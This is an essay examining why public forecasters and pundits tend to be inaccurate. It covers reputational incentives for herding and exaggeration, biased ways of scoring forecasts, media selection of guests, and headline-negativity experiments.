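Denrell and Fang tested the model in two laboratory experiments and on a survey of professional economists. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), a *Harvard Business Review* interview with Denrell, reports that people who made wild but successful bets in the laboratory were on average the worst predictors. Denrell thought that personality drove the wild predictions in the laboratory, where participants had no television ratings to gain.

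*The Wall Street Journal* ran the survey, in which about 50 economists made forecasts every six months. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) reproduces a *Boston Globe* account of Denrell and Fang's test, which used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. One analyst predicted six, more than anyone else, and had the worst record in the survey, with forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

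Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, whose forecasts were the most accurate in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of a few who had correctly forecast high inflation when most economists expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which led him to conclude that people had money to spend. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Three rankings are too few to judge his accuracy, but a newspaper reader who knew only the story about the jeans maker would have had even less evidence.

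The survey is weaker evidence than the model. According to a post on Daily Speculations, an investors' blog, the data cover only three years and the measure of success is unusual. The definition of "extreme" also guarantees part of the result, since an economist who stays close to the average can never correctly forecast an outcome 20% away from it. The threshold is also low. If economists expect an interest rate of 1%, a rate of 1.2% counts as extreme, though that is a far smaller surprise than the financial crash of 2008. Percentage errors also look large when rates are that low, as US short-term rates were for part of the period.

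Overreaction may not be the only reason for the bold forecasts. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) uses the same newspaper's panel to examine whether forecasters have incentives to be more extreme than their real beliefs. An economist who exaggerates for attention may have better judgment than her record suggests, but this makes no difference to a reader who relies on her published forecasts.

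Denrell goes further than his evidence when he says that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all", and that even two in a row are more likely to be a fluke. Both claims depend on how many well-informed forecasters there are, which the survey cannot establish for other fields. He accepts that a forecaster can be both famous and good, as he thinks Silver is. In his view, Silver said what many others were saying in 2012, only more precisely, and so was not bold.

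Listeners can also learn from a forecaster's reasoning, whatever the outcome. The economist Nouriel Roubini became known as "Dr. Doom" after warning of the housing crash in a 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund. FT Alphaville argues that the speech would have been useful even if he had been wrong about the severity of the recession, because he explained how a fall in house prices could spread through the financial system. An audience that can follow such an argument has another way to judge the speaker, although most viewers would need help to tell a sound argument from one that only sounds good.

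### Scoring forecasters only after disasters

After the 2008 crisis, journalists looked for people who had predicted it, but they seldom look for people who correctly predicted an uneventful year. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that choosing cases this way can make a deliberately bad forecaster look better than a perfect one.

In the simulation, one third of the variation in outcomes is predictable and the rest is chance. The "perfect" forecaster knows all of the predictable part. The "extremist" knows it too, but always adds 2.5 to the forecast, two and a half times the typical spread of the outcomes. A third forecaster always predicts the average.

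| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst over all cases but the best among the cases with the highest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, and they were so high mostly because of chance that nobody could have foreseen. The perfect forecasts for these cases average about 0.7, while the extremist's average about 3.2, which is slightly closer to the actual outcomes.

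Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in real data, using four statistical models to forecast US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over the whole period scored worse than a simpler one when the researchers counted only the most extreme tenth or so of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also seemed, implausibly, to forecast inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter.

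Their remedy is to score every case. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasts, if grouped, should be grouped by what the forecaster predicted. To judge a pundit who warns of crashes, one would collect every occasion on which he said a crash was likely and count how often a crash followed. Starting from the crashes and asking who predicted them rewards anyone who predicts one every year, because it leaves out the years without a crash.

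### Judging a probability by one outcome

Even a viewer who writes down a forecast and checks the result can misjudge the forecast. When someone gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, many people call the forecast wrong. Dan Gardner, Tetlock's co-author, calls this the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy". In *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, he applies the term to people who were certain that experts had erred in giving Trump a 10% or 20% chance in 2016. *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) makes the same point about scientific forecasts that call an event unlikely.

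In *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, Yeung (2014) tested how much wording alone affects such judgments. In the first experiment, participants read a fellow student's prediction for a football game between universities A and B. Some read that A had a 70% chance of winning, and others that B had a 30% chance, which is the same forecast. B then won, so both versions had a Brier score of 0.49. Across seven experiments, people rated a forecast as more accurate when it named the outcome that occurred, even when that forecast gave the worse probability, and even when they had seen both versions and agreed that they were equivalent.

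People may judge a missed forecast more harshly because of how they read the probability beforehand. In five studies, Shen, Nero and colleagues compared forecasts of a team's chance of winning with statistically equivalent forecasts of its winning margin. People who saw the chance of winning thought the favourite more likely to win than those who saw the margin. If people take 70% to mean something closer to certainty, they will feel misled more often than they should.

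A single outcome is still some evidence of who is more accurate. If one forecaster gave Clinton a 70% chance of winning in 2016 and another gave her 95%, they left her a 30% and a 5% chance of losing, so her defeat was six times as probable if the first forecaster was right. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now put about 86% on the first. Gardner likewise says that the lower the probability someone gave to an event that happened, the more likely the forecast was off. But an audience that only checks who was on the right side of 50% would mark both forecasters wrong and learn nothing about which was more accurate.

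Forecasts that give a range have a similar weakness. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) asked people to judge forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions that gave a range and a most likely value. People counted a forecast as accurate if the result fell inside the range or on its edge, and paid little attention to how far the result was from the most likely value. A forecaster can therefore look accurate by giving a range so wide that it is of little use.

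Forecasters who give probabilities may be safest choosing a number slightly below 50%. FT Alphaville describes a "40 per cent rule" that economic forecasters use, and says that Roubini used it in 2010 when asked about a second US recession. The forecaster can claim to have warned of a recession if one comes, and to have called it less likely than not if it doesn't. If recessions start in one year out of ten, someone who says 40% every year will have an average Brier score of 0.18, where lower is better. That is twice the score of someone who says 10%, but a viewer would need many years of forecasts to notice the difference.

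## The view that forecasters are protecting their reputations

The 40 per cent rule lets a forecaster choose a number for its effect on her reputation. Some economists think such choices are common. In their view, forecasters know more than they say and publish whatever most helps their careers. That may mean staying close to their colleagues' forecasts to avoid being the only one who is wrong, or exaggerating in the hope of standing out if they turn out to be right.

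### Staying with the crowd

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) turned this idea into a model of managers who copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. The same reasoning applies to forecasts.

Suppose that Ann makes a yes-or-no forecast and Ben then makes his. Each forecaster is either "smart" or "dumb", and nobody, including Ann and Ben, knows which. Smart forecasters have real evidence, while dumb ones have only noise that they mistake for evidence. The important assumption is that smart forecasters tend to be wrong together, because they look at the same evidence, which sometimes misleads them all. Agreement is therefore a sign of being smart.

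To put invented numbers on this, let each have a 50% chance of being smart. All smart forecasters see the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and dumb ones are right half the time. If both report honestly, the audience should reach these conclusions once it knows the outcome:

| Chance that Ben is smart | Ben was right | Ben was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He agreed with Ann | 64% | 53% |
| He disagreed with Ann | 47% | 20% |

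Here Keynes's remark is literally true. Ben comes out better if he is wrong with Ann than if he is right without her.

Suppose that Ben's evidence contradicts Ann's forecast. If the two outcomes seemed equally likely at first, they now seem equally likely again, because his evidence is as good as hers. Reporting his evidence would leave him with an average reputation of 33%, and copying her would leave him with 58%, so he copies her. An audience that realizes he is doing this will learn nothing from his agreement and leave his reputation at 50%. But it would still lower his reputation to 33% if he disagreed, so he keeps copying, and the audience gets only Ann's information from the two forecasts.

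Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required smart people's errors to be correlated. In a comment with the same title as their article, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that herding usually happens without this correlation. Suppose that everyone thinks a recession is 75% likely, perhaps because Ann has just predicted one. Ben has evidence against a recession, of a kind that is right 60% of the time. It lowers his estimate only to 67%, so predicting a recession is still his best chance of looking right.

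Forecasters can also agree for good reasons. If Ben copies Ann because her forecast has taught him something, he becomes more accurate. Honest forecasters with the same data will also cluster, and sometimes they will all be wrong. In the autumn of 2000, none of the 50 "Blue Chip" economic forecasters predicted the 2001 recession. The American Prospect's *Economists Expect Stronger Fourth Quarter* attributes this to herding, but if each forecaster had privately put the chance of a recession at 20%, each could honestly have forecast growth.

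### Exaggerating to win

Herding makes sense when being wrong alone is costly. When being right alone is valuable, forecasters have the opposite incentive.

Suppose that 100 forecasters must say whether an event will happen, and those who are right split a prize equally. All of them think the event is 80% likely, and 99 say it will happen. If the last forecaster agrees, she has an 80% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize, so her expected share is 0.8%. If she says it won't happen, she has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize, so her expected share is 20%. She can therefore expect to win 25 times as much by giving the answer she thinks is probably wrong.

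Others will join her until both answers have the same expected payoff. This happens when 80 forecasters say yes and 20 say no, and each can expect 1% of the prize. They appear to disagree, although they all believe the same thing. If employers also punish errors, fewer forecasters dissent. About 13 say no when a wrong answer costs them 1% of the prize, and about five say no when it costs them 5%.

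*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) developed this model and tested it on 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US growth, made by 129 firms between 1976 and 1995. The forecasts come from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that surveys professional economists and honours the most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner. Firms take part voluntarily, so journalists have good reason not to embarrass the least accurate.

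If the model is right, firms that gain most from publicity should stray furthest from the average forecast. Independent forecasters, who have only their own names to sell, differed from it by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. Banks also stayed close to the average forecast, while securities firms strayed further.

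Straying from the consensus did not make the firms more accurate. Over the whole period, the consensus beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms beat the consensus in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none did in both. A firm that cared only about accuracy could have copied the previous month's consensus, which the newsletter had already published.

The evidence that forecasters stray from the consensus strategically is indirect, as Laster and colleagues acknowledge. People who start their own forecasting firms may be unusually sure of their views, and so may stray because they believe their forecasts. The type of firm also explains only about a tenth of the variation in how far forecasts strayed.

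Competition can also remove the incentive for honesty that the Brier score normally provides. Two rivals might both think an event 70% likely and compete for a prize for the better score. If one says 70% and the other 71%, the second wins whenever the event happens, and she expects to worsen her own score by only 0.0001. Her rival can respond with 72%, and so on up to 100%. LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarises a 2007 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler that reaches the same general conclusion, that forecasters who want to beat each other state more extreme probabilities than they believe. Lichtendahl and Winkler advise listeners to move such probabilities back towards 50%.

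### Reputational cheap talk

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *Reputational cheap talk* that, even without a prize to win, an expert who wants people to think her accurate usually won't say what she believes if her audience is clever. In economics, "cheap talk" means statements that matter only through what listeners conclude from them.

Suppose that everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and an economist's private evidence points to 4%. She considers the public expectation and her own evidence equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 3%. The argument then runs as follows:

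1. The audience wants to know how good her private evidence is, since it already has the public expectation. If it trusts her to be honest, it can work backwards from 3% and infer that her evidence pointed to 4%.
2. When the growth figure arrives, the audience compares it with 4%, not with 3%.
3. She expects growth of 3%, so she expects her evidence to look one point too high.
4. She would look better informed if the audience thought that her evidence had pointed to 3%. She can create this impression by forecasting 2.5%.

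A clever audience will anticipate this and stop taking her numbers at face value. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) describes a version of the model in which she can then credibly reveal only whether her evidence lies above or below the public expectation, not by how much, so her wish to seem well informed makes her forecasts less informative.

The problem arises because the audience uses the forecast to judge the forecaster. If it only averaged her errors, 3% would be her best forecast. Scoring rules such as the Brier score therefore have an advantage over a thoughtful employer who tries to work out what she knew.

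The result also changes if the expert knows how good she is. Well-informed people have more reason to depart from the public expectation, so an extreme forecast can be a sign of good information, and she may exaggerate to appear well informed.

Marinovic and colleagues repeat a story from *The Economist* about a sample of London dustmen who were surprisingly good at forecasting the economy, and suggest that this was because the dustmen had no reputations to protect. The story might equally show that professional forecasters knew little.

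### When forecasters herd and when they are bold

Marinovic and colleagues combined the two incentives in one model and estimated it from *BusinessWeek*'s annual survey of growth forecasts between 1972 and 2004. They found that the desire to stand out outweighed the desire to fit in among the economists surveyed. A forecaster aiming only for accuracy would have given her private information a weight of 0.13 and the public expectation a weight of 0.87, but the economists gave their private information a weight of 0.27. If an economist's private information pointed to growth three points above the public expectation, she should have raised her forecast by 0.4 points, but typically raised it by 0.8.

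Overconfident forecasters would produce the same numbers without any strategy. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) favour a similar explanation, that forecasters sincerely overreact to their own news. Anonymous surveys ought to separate the explanations, because nobody can win fame in them. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters were even more spread out than those in *BusinessWeek*. However, people in the industry told them that forecasters often submit the same numbers to anonymous and named surveys.

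*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) offers better evidence that forecasters are strategic. Forecasters overreacted to their own information and underreacted to public information, such as the previous survey's average, as people would if they wanted to differ from one another. If they were simply prone to overreact, they should have overreacted to both. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it keeps secret for five years, showed neither error, though its staff may also be better forecasters. Broer and Kohlhas had found a more mixed response to public information, which Gemmi and Valchev attribute partly to a difference in method.

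Other studies, mostly of economists and stock analysts, help to show when each incentive is likely to win:

| | Favours herding | Favours boldness |
|---|---|---|
| How the audience judges | It assesses each forecaster's ability separately | It rewards whoever comes closest |
| What forecasters know of their own ability | Little | They know that they are well informed |
| Career | They still have to earn a reputation | They are already established |
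| What the employer wants | Advice for its own planning | Publicity |
| The question | Distant and very uncertain | Closer, with more information available |

The evidence on careers comes mainly from stock analysts, and the less experienced ones herd more. *BusinessWeek*'s older and better-established economists also made more extreme forecasts, which were less accurate. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* suggests two reasons why a high reputation discourages herding: it gives people confidence in their own information and protects them if they are wrong. But other results on analysts conflict. Some studies find exaggeration in their earnings forecasts, while another study finds herding in their stock recommendations.

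Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2020), in *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises*, argue that economists who earn money from both accuracy and publicity stay near the consensus most of the time, and make a bold call when they think they know something others don't. They found that a lopsided spread of forecasts helped to predict surprises across a wide range of US economic figures, so at least some bold forecasts contain real information.

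Pundits probably face more pressure to be bold than these economists do, because pundits depend on publicity and few people keep track of their wrong forecasts. But a pundit with a partisan audience may also have to avoid offending it.

### Holding back true advice

The economist Stephen Morris (2001) shows in *Political Correctness* how an honest adviser can withhold the truth for fear of seeming biased. One of his examples is a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. If she said what she thought, officials might take her for a sympathiser and discount her advice on everything else.

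Suppose that officials give her a 50% chance of being unbiased. An unbiased analyst reports her evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while a biased one always recommends better relations. The officials later find out which policy was right, and revise their opinion of her:

| What she recommended | Chance that she is unbiased |
|---|---|
| Better relations, and she was right | 44% |
| Better relations, and she was wrong | 17% |
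| No change, right or wrong | 100% |

The adviser loses standing if she recommends better relations, even if events prove her right, because a biased analyst would have recommended the same thing. She gains standing if she opposes them, even if she is wrong. This gives her a reason to lie, although she wants exactly what the officials want and cares about her reputation only so that they will listen to her later. Morris shows that if later decisions matter enough, her advice conveys nothing, because officials know she would have given the same advice whatever she believed.

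An earlier draft, Morris (1997), applies similar reasoning to competence. Incompetent scientists report surprising results more often, so a good scientist who sees something very surprising may keep quiet about it until more conventional results have earned her a reputation.

Morris offers a theory and no data, but the theory could easily apply to forecasts. A commentator who predicts his own party's defeat may look disloyal, and so may an AI researcher whose forecast matches those of people her colleagues distrust. If the other party then won, that would show the commentator was right, but it wouldn't prove he was loyal. Concern for reputation also has benefits, because it restrains advisers who really are biased. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm.

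### When one error costs more than the other

A forecaster may also lean to one side because the errors on the other side are worse. Suppose that failing to warn of a storm costs M and a false alarm costs F. If the chance of a storm is p, a warning is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (M + F)

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to warn whenever the chance of a storm is above 1/6, or about 17%. Over 100 days with a 20% chance of a storm, a forecaster who always warns will raise 80 false alarms, while one who never warns will miss 20 storms, which is as bad as 100 false alarms. Always warning is therefore the better choice, even though four out of five warnings are false alarms.

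The same logic applies to forecasts of quantities. If underestimating inflation is five times as bad per point as overestimating it, the best single forecast has a five-in-six chance of being too high. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* proposes this as a simpler explanation of biased economic forecasts than strategic competition, and shows that the usual tests can't distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one for whom errors in one direction are worse.

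A forecaster who weighs the public's losses serves the public by warning early, but one who weighs her own losses may warn too often or too seldom. A bank's economist might lose clients over a false alarm about a recession, but share the blame with the whole profession for missing one. If a false alarm would hurt her five times as much as a missed recession, she will stay silent until she thinks a recession is more than 83% likely.

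Some television weather forecasters have overstated the chance of rain, apparently to avoid blame. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Local stations in Kansas City exaggerated more. When they said that rain was certain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. Saying 50% every time instead would have earned them a better Brier score (0.25 instead of 0.33). Silver's explanation is that viewers blame the forecaster for an unexpected shower but are pleased by an unexpected dry day. Lack of skill is a less likely cause, because every station had access to government forecasts, which were much better calibrated.

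An inflated probability doesn't help viewers whose costs differ. A builder who covers his materials whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10% will do so needlessly if the forecaster reports a 5% chance as 20%. If the forecaster reported 5%, the builder and every other viewer could apply their own thresholds.

### Why famous pundits refuse to be scored

Famous pundits also avoid scored contests partly because they have more to lose. As Gardner and Tetlock argued in their reply to Hanson in Cato Unbound, even a fairly good score could disappoint a columnist's fans. The columnist would probably do little better than those fans and somewhat worse than simple rules that extend past trends. It is therefore safer for the columnist to keep making claims that sound bold but are too vague to score.

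Experts inside companies have similar reasons to refuse, since an open contest might show that they barely outperform their junior assistants. Gardner and Tetlock present all this as a hypothesis and offer no data on pundits who declined. But simple rules beat the average expert in Tetlock's study, so most pundits could expect to lose to a rule anyone can apply for free.

Refusing to enter would be riskier if audiences took it as a bad sign. The best forecasters would then enter to set themselves apart, the next best would enter to avoid being grouped with the worst, and eventually only the worst would still refuse. But as long as nearly all famous pundits refuse, audiences can learn almost nothing about any one of them from a refusal.

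Unknown forecasters have the opposite incentive. They have no public reputation to lose, and a good score may be their best chance of gaining one. A voluntary contest will therefore tend to attract them rather than famous pundits, so its results may provide little evidence about the forecasters most people follow.

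## The view that the media pick the wrong forecasters

Famous pundits can refuse to have their forecasts scored because the people who put them on air seldom ask for a score. Some critics therefore blame the editors, producers and social media ranking software that determine whom the public hears. They say this selection favors traits that have little to do with accuracy.

### How guests get on air

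The political commentator Matt Lewis described the process from the guest's side in The Week's *How to become a cable news pundit*. Bookers, the producers who find guests, want a job title to show on screen and a clip of an earlier TV appearance. They don't insist on the clip on public holidays, when the regular guests are away. Lewis once spent about four hours on MSNBC because Sarah Palin announced on 3 July 2009 that she was resigning as governor of Alaska. Another programme had him discuss whether shy bladder syndrome is a disability, a subject on which he claims no expertise.

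Bookers also listen to how people talk. During the 1991 Gulf War, US networks held "pre-interviews" to weed out experts who used jargon or went on too long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Celebrities of War*. The researchers who booked guests wanted someone who could "give good bite", according to Bretonniere's *Giving Good Bite*. An MSNBC executive later said that his bookers could judge a guest "in five seconds", while his counterpart at CNN said that credentials were what counted, Adweek reported. Choosing guests by their credentials may not find better forecasters, since qualifications made little difference to accuracy in Tetlock's study.

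Newspaper reporters have similar habits. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) reviews research showing that they look for experts who are nearby, free at short notice, articulate and willing to state clear opinions. One of the most important factors is whether another journalist has already used the expert, so one interview can lead to many more. Some experts also work hard to be chosen. Danish financial reporters interviewed for *Idealer og praksis for kildevalg* depended on analysts at private firms, who wanted to be quoted as often as possible and often had their own agendas.

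Political programmes want guests who represent a side. In 2024 NBC hired Ronna McDaniel, who had just stepped down as head of the Republican National Committee, on a reported $300,000 contract, then dropped her within days after its own journalists objected. Other networks have also paid party figures (Michigan Public, 2024). When the CNN presenter Don Lemon complained about guests who mislead viewers, his colleague Chris Cuomo replied that under such a standard "I'd have very few people on this show". According to CJR, a journalism magazine, Cuomo argued that viewers should hear the best case a president's chosen defender can make. That is a fair reason to interview advocates, but a poor reason to ask them for election forecasts.

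Interviewers ask for predictions, sometimes from people who would rather not make them. A financial commentator recalls in The Reformed Broker's *Conviction and Certainty* that he probably "annoyed" a producer by having no price target and no view on where the market would end the year. She was used to guests from brokerage firms, whose job is to have both. Danish researchers cited by Time call the exchange between journalists and scientists a "speculative tango". The journalist presses for a firm prediction, and if the scientist cooperates, each encourages the other to go beyond the evidence.

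Even a sound forecast can mislead viewers if it covers a different period from the one they care about. In an interview with Michigan Public (2014), a financial pundit described a trader on television who urges people to sell. The trader is thinking about today and tomorrow, while the viewer is trying to fund a retirement that will last 10 or 20 years.

### Why this favours hedgehogs

Bookers select worse forecasters when they choose guests for traits that tend to accompany inaccuracy. If they chose for something unrelated to accuracy, such as who was free that evening, their guests would be about as accurate as the average expert. The most important of the harmful traits is probably giving short, unqualified answers. A hedgehog can often say what will happen and why in one sentence, while a fox needs several because the answer includes qualifications.

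Suppose a booker talks to 50 hedgehogs and 50 foxes, and 60% of the hedgehogs but only 20% of the foxes give a crisp answer. If she invites everyone who does, she gets 30 hedgehogs and 10 foxes. If the same percentages of those guests are crisp on air, and she invites only them back, she has 18 hedgehogs and two foxes. Hedgehogs were half of the candidates and are now 90% of the regulars, although the booker never asked whether anyone's forecasts came true.

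Inviting one guest from each side also adds errors. If a Republican gives her party a 90% chance of winning and a Democrat says the same of his, one of them will have a Brier score of 0.01 and the other 0.81. Their average is 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 each would have scored by saying 50%.

Research cited by Time found that German reporters covering Covid-19 tended to pick scientists with strong expertise in the subject, though earlier studies had mostly found a weak link between scientific expertise and media appearances.

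Some guests also decline to predict. *Expertise as contingency-reduction* (Krause and Gilles, 2026) examined 37 long interviews with academics about the war in Ukraine, on two German public television programmes that together drew about six million viewers. Presenters repeatedly asked about the future, and one asked for a professor's "gut feeling" on whether there would be war. The academics mostly ruled out some outcomes and described several others that remained possible. Foxes answer in the same way, and the programmes kept inviting these academics back. One programme filled 17 interviews with just six of them. But Krause and Gilles did not analyse the answers of the former generals, journalists and think-tank staff who also appeared, or score anyone's accuracy.

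### The headline experiments

The best evidence on whether tone attracts an audience comes from headlines, because a website can show different visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. Upworthy, a US site known for its clickbait, did this thousands of times between 2013 and 2015. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) started with 22,743 of these experiments and kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines. Those included 53,699 headlines, which visitors had seen more than 205 million times.

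In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was only 1.39%, so one negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views. Other features of a headline can matter far more. For one story about cannabis, the best of four headlines had a click rate of 0.94% and the worst 0.58%.

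Negative words increased clicks most in stories about government and the economy, which pundits often discuss. But the study is weaker evidence that predictions of doom attract audiences than its title suggests. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, while words associated with fear reduced them, which the researchers had not expected. Anger made no clear difference. Upworthy also randomised whole headlines, not single words, so the negative headlines may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for length and complexity did not capture. Tetlock found pessimists and optimists equally accurate, so a gloomy forecaster is not necessarily a bad one.

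Later checks have largely upheld the result for Upworthy's own readers. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive of experiments, reports that 22% of them may not have been properly randomised, probably because a web cache showed everyone the same headline for a while. Robertson and colleagues dropped those experiments and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, confirmed the effect of negative words, but the effect of positive words did not hold up when they used a language model to judge tone.

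*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* draws on much broader evidence than the Upworthy data. It covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative language, although the effect varied greatly between platforms. Five further experiments with 8,369 people suggest this is because readers respond differently depending on what they want. People looking for credible information took negative wording as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them, and engaged less. The same wording could be more appealing to people looking for enjoyment. These results count against any general rule that negative headlines attract more readers.

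### Ranking by engagement

An editor picks a few forecasters in advance for a whole audience, while a social media platform lets almost anyone post and then decides what each user sees first. To rank posts by engagement, the platform estimates how likely the user is to click on, like, reply to or share each one, multiplies each probability by a weight for that action, and adds up the results.

Suppose a ranking formula counts one reply as much as ten likes. Out of every 1,000 people who see a cautious forecast, 20 like it and two reply, for a score of 40. A forecast of certain disaster gets the same 20 likes but ten replies, for a score of 120. It ranks higher even if everyone who replies calls it nonsense. An editor might remember that the forecaster was wrong last year, but the formula doesn't account for this unless someone adds the forecaster's track record to it.

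When a platform changes how it ranks posts, different publishers succeed. Upworthy's stories spread widely on Facebook in 2013, when the platform favoured posts that drew clicks. They became less visible once Facebook gave priority to other signs of interest, such as comments, shares and time spent reading.

In a seven-week field experiment on X, researchers randomly assigned active users to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one. According to the summary in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), users who switched to the ranked feed engaged more and moved towards more conservative opinions, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. The ranked feed also favoured political activists over traditional news outlets. Ranking can therefore change whom people hear from, and some of its influence may persist after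 they turn it off. The experiment doesn't show whether ranking makes the forecasts people see less accurate, since activists are not necessarily worse forecasters than journalists.

Platforms could probably rank posts differently and keep their users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' defaults in an experiment with 9,386 people, and found that polarization could fall without reducing engagement. Four were designed to reduce polarization and the fifth to improve people's knowledge of the news. None ranked forecasters by their track records, so the experiment does not show whether users would accept that too.

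### Whether the media only pass on what audiences want

Media firms can reply, as Ezra Klein did on their behalf, that they give viewers what they want. Even a critic's account of television booking fits this reply. Ariana Pekary, a producer who booked guests for one of MSNBC's most popular programmes, resigned in 2020 and wrote that the job "forces skilled journalists to make bad decisions on a daily basis". The Hill quotes her as saying that in her earlier career in public radio she had never seen a decision that depended on how a guest would "rate". But ratings measure what people watch, so a network that books guests for their ratings is following its audience.

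Producers can still misjudge that audience. Pekary also wrote that context and facts often seemed "too cumbersome for the audience", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Lawrence O’Donnell producer blasts ‘ratings scheme’ at MSNBC after leaving network*. Producers who never try including more of them can't learn from ratings whether this belief is wrong. Outlets may be making the same mistake with headlines, which have grown longer and more negative over the past 20 years at good and bad outlets alike, according to the Max Planck Society's *Journalism*. If negative wording gains nothing on average, as the tests on 398 platforms indicate, many outlets may be copying a style that their own readers don't reward.

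Some choices of forecaster have little to do with audience demand, such as booking a pundit because he is free on a public holiday or quoting an expert because a rival newspaper did. Journalists' own values also matter. *When quotes matter* (Jarreau, 2014) reports a survey experiment in which science communicators found a press release more newsworthy when a quotation from an outside expert made it controversial. The quotation did not have this effect on those who attached great importance to reliable facts.

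Bloggers and newsletter writers have no editor, so studying them could help show whether editors or audiences cause the problem. If audiences do, the most popular of these writers should be more overconfident than the rest too, but if editors do, they should not be. Social media complicates the comparison because ranking formulas can determine which posts people see, much as an editor would. An email newsletter avoids this because it goes to every subscriber, however they react to it.

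| Are the most popular forecasters more overconfident? | If editors are the cause | If engagement ranking is the cause | If audiences are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| On television | Yes | No | Yes |
| In a feed ranked by engagement | No | Yes | Yes |
| In email newsletters | No | No | Yes |

Audiences and editors may both favor overconfident forecasters. If popularity and overconfidence are correlated in newsletters, but more strongly on television, then editors are adding to a preference that audiences already have.

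Testing this view requires writers who built their audiences without television or a ranked feed, because a famous columnist can bring her viewers to a newsletter. Podcasts are less useful because many hosts choose guests as a television booker would. In April 2025, according to Time, the commentator Douglas Murray challenged the podcaster Joe Rogan on air about inviting so many people who had "appointed themselves experts". The closest thing to such a test so far is a comparison of professional pundits with amateurs, who have no editor to please.

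## The view that the charge against public forecasters is overstated

All of these explanations assume that public forecasters are about as bad as Tetlock's study suggests. Some writers think that judgment is unfair, either because Tetlock asked the wrong kind of question or because the usual scores leave out things that matter. Others have examined long-range technology forecasts and found them more accurate than their reputation suggests.

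### Forecasts of what a policy would do

John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in a 2011 reply to Gardner and Tetlock. He agreed that economists are poor at predicting events, but thought this was often a sign that markets were working. If people knew that shares would rise tomorrow, they would buy them today, raising the price until nobody could tell which way it would go next. Bank runs are unpredictable for a similar reason, because depositors who expected one tomorrow would withdraw their money today.

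Cochrane also argued that economists mostly work on conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if a government does something, such as how much less rich people would work if it raised their taxes. An unconditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen, such as whether unemployment will fall next quarter. He compared asking the average economist about next quarter's unemployment to asking a researcher who studies the physics of tornadoes whether it will rain at the weekend.

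Unconditional forecasters can rely on patterns they don't understand. For example, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates predicts recessions well, but a government could not prevent a recession by changing the gap. Conditional forecasts require understanding causes. Cochrane thinks hedgehogs are better at this because they stick to a few principles, such as supply and demand, while other people get lost in detail. His main example is the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not lower unemployment and would lead to stagflation (a stagnant economy with high inflation), as happened in the 1970s.

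But Cochrane chose Friedman because Friedman was right, and a fair test would also count the hedgehogs whose simple theories failed. In Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock replied that such a test would be very hard to run, because governments seldom do exactly what the forecaster had in mind. They added that there is almost no evidence that experts predict policy changes any better than economic or military outcomes. A conditional forecast is therefore of limited use to a listener who wants to know what will happen, when nobody knows whether the condition will be met. But the lack of evidence doesn't refute Cochrane, who claims to know what would follow from a policy, not whether a government will adopt it.

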